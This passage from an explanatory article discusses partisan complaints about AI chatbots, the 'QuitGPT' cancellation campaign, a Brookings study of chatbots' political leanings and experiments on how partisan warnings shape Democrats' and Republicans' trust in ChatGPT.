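Democrats have made different complaints. In 2019, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez warned that technology can automate human bias, and later research has found racial and gender bias in AI summaries of political news. More recent complaints are about AI companies' money and political connections. The companies and their executives have become large campaign donors. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review reported on "QuitGPT", a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison described it as a nascent movement among left-wing organisers, and it's unclear how large it has become. Its message is similar to the strong warning they gave Democrats, which also linked OpenAI to Trump through Altman's donation.

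Some Democrats also fear that Trump's order will push chatbots to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. If that still holds, most chatbots' answers give Democrats little reason for this fear. But the warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study made Democrats more suspicious even though all participants talked with the same model under the same instructions.

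Who gives the warning probably matters. The experiment's warnings didn't come from any named politician, but a Democrat who hears Trump call ChatGPT left-wing might trust it more. Republicans might also be less receptive to the accusation than they were in 2023, since OpenAI's reputation has improved among them relative to its reputation among Democrats. In Berry's experiment on social media moderation, a single tweet from a party leader had no consistent effect on people's views, but the tweet made a general argument about speech and didn't accuse a company of opposing the reader's party.
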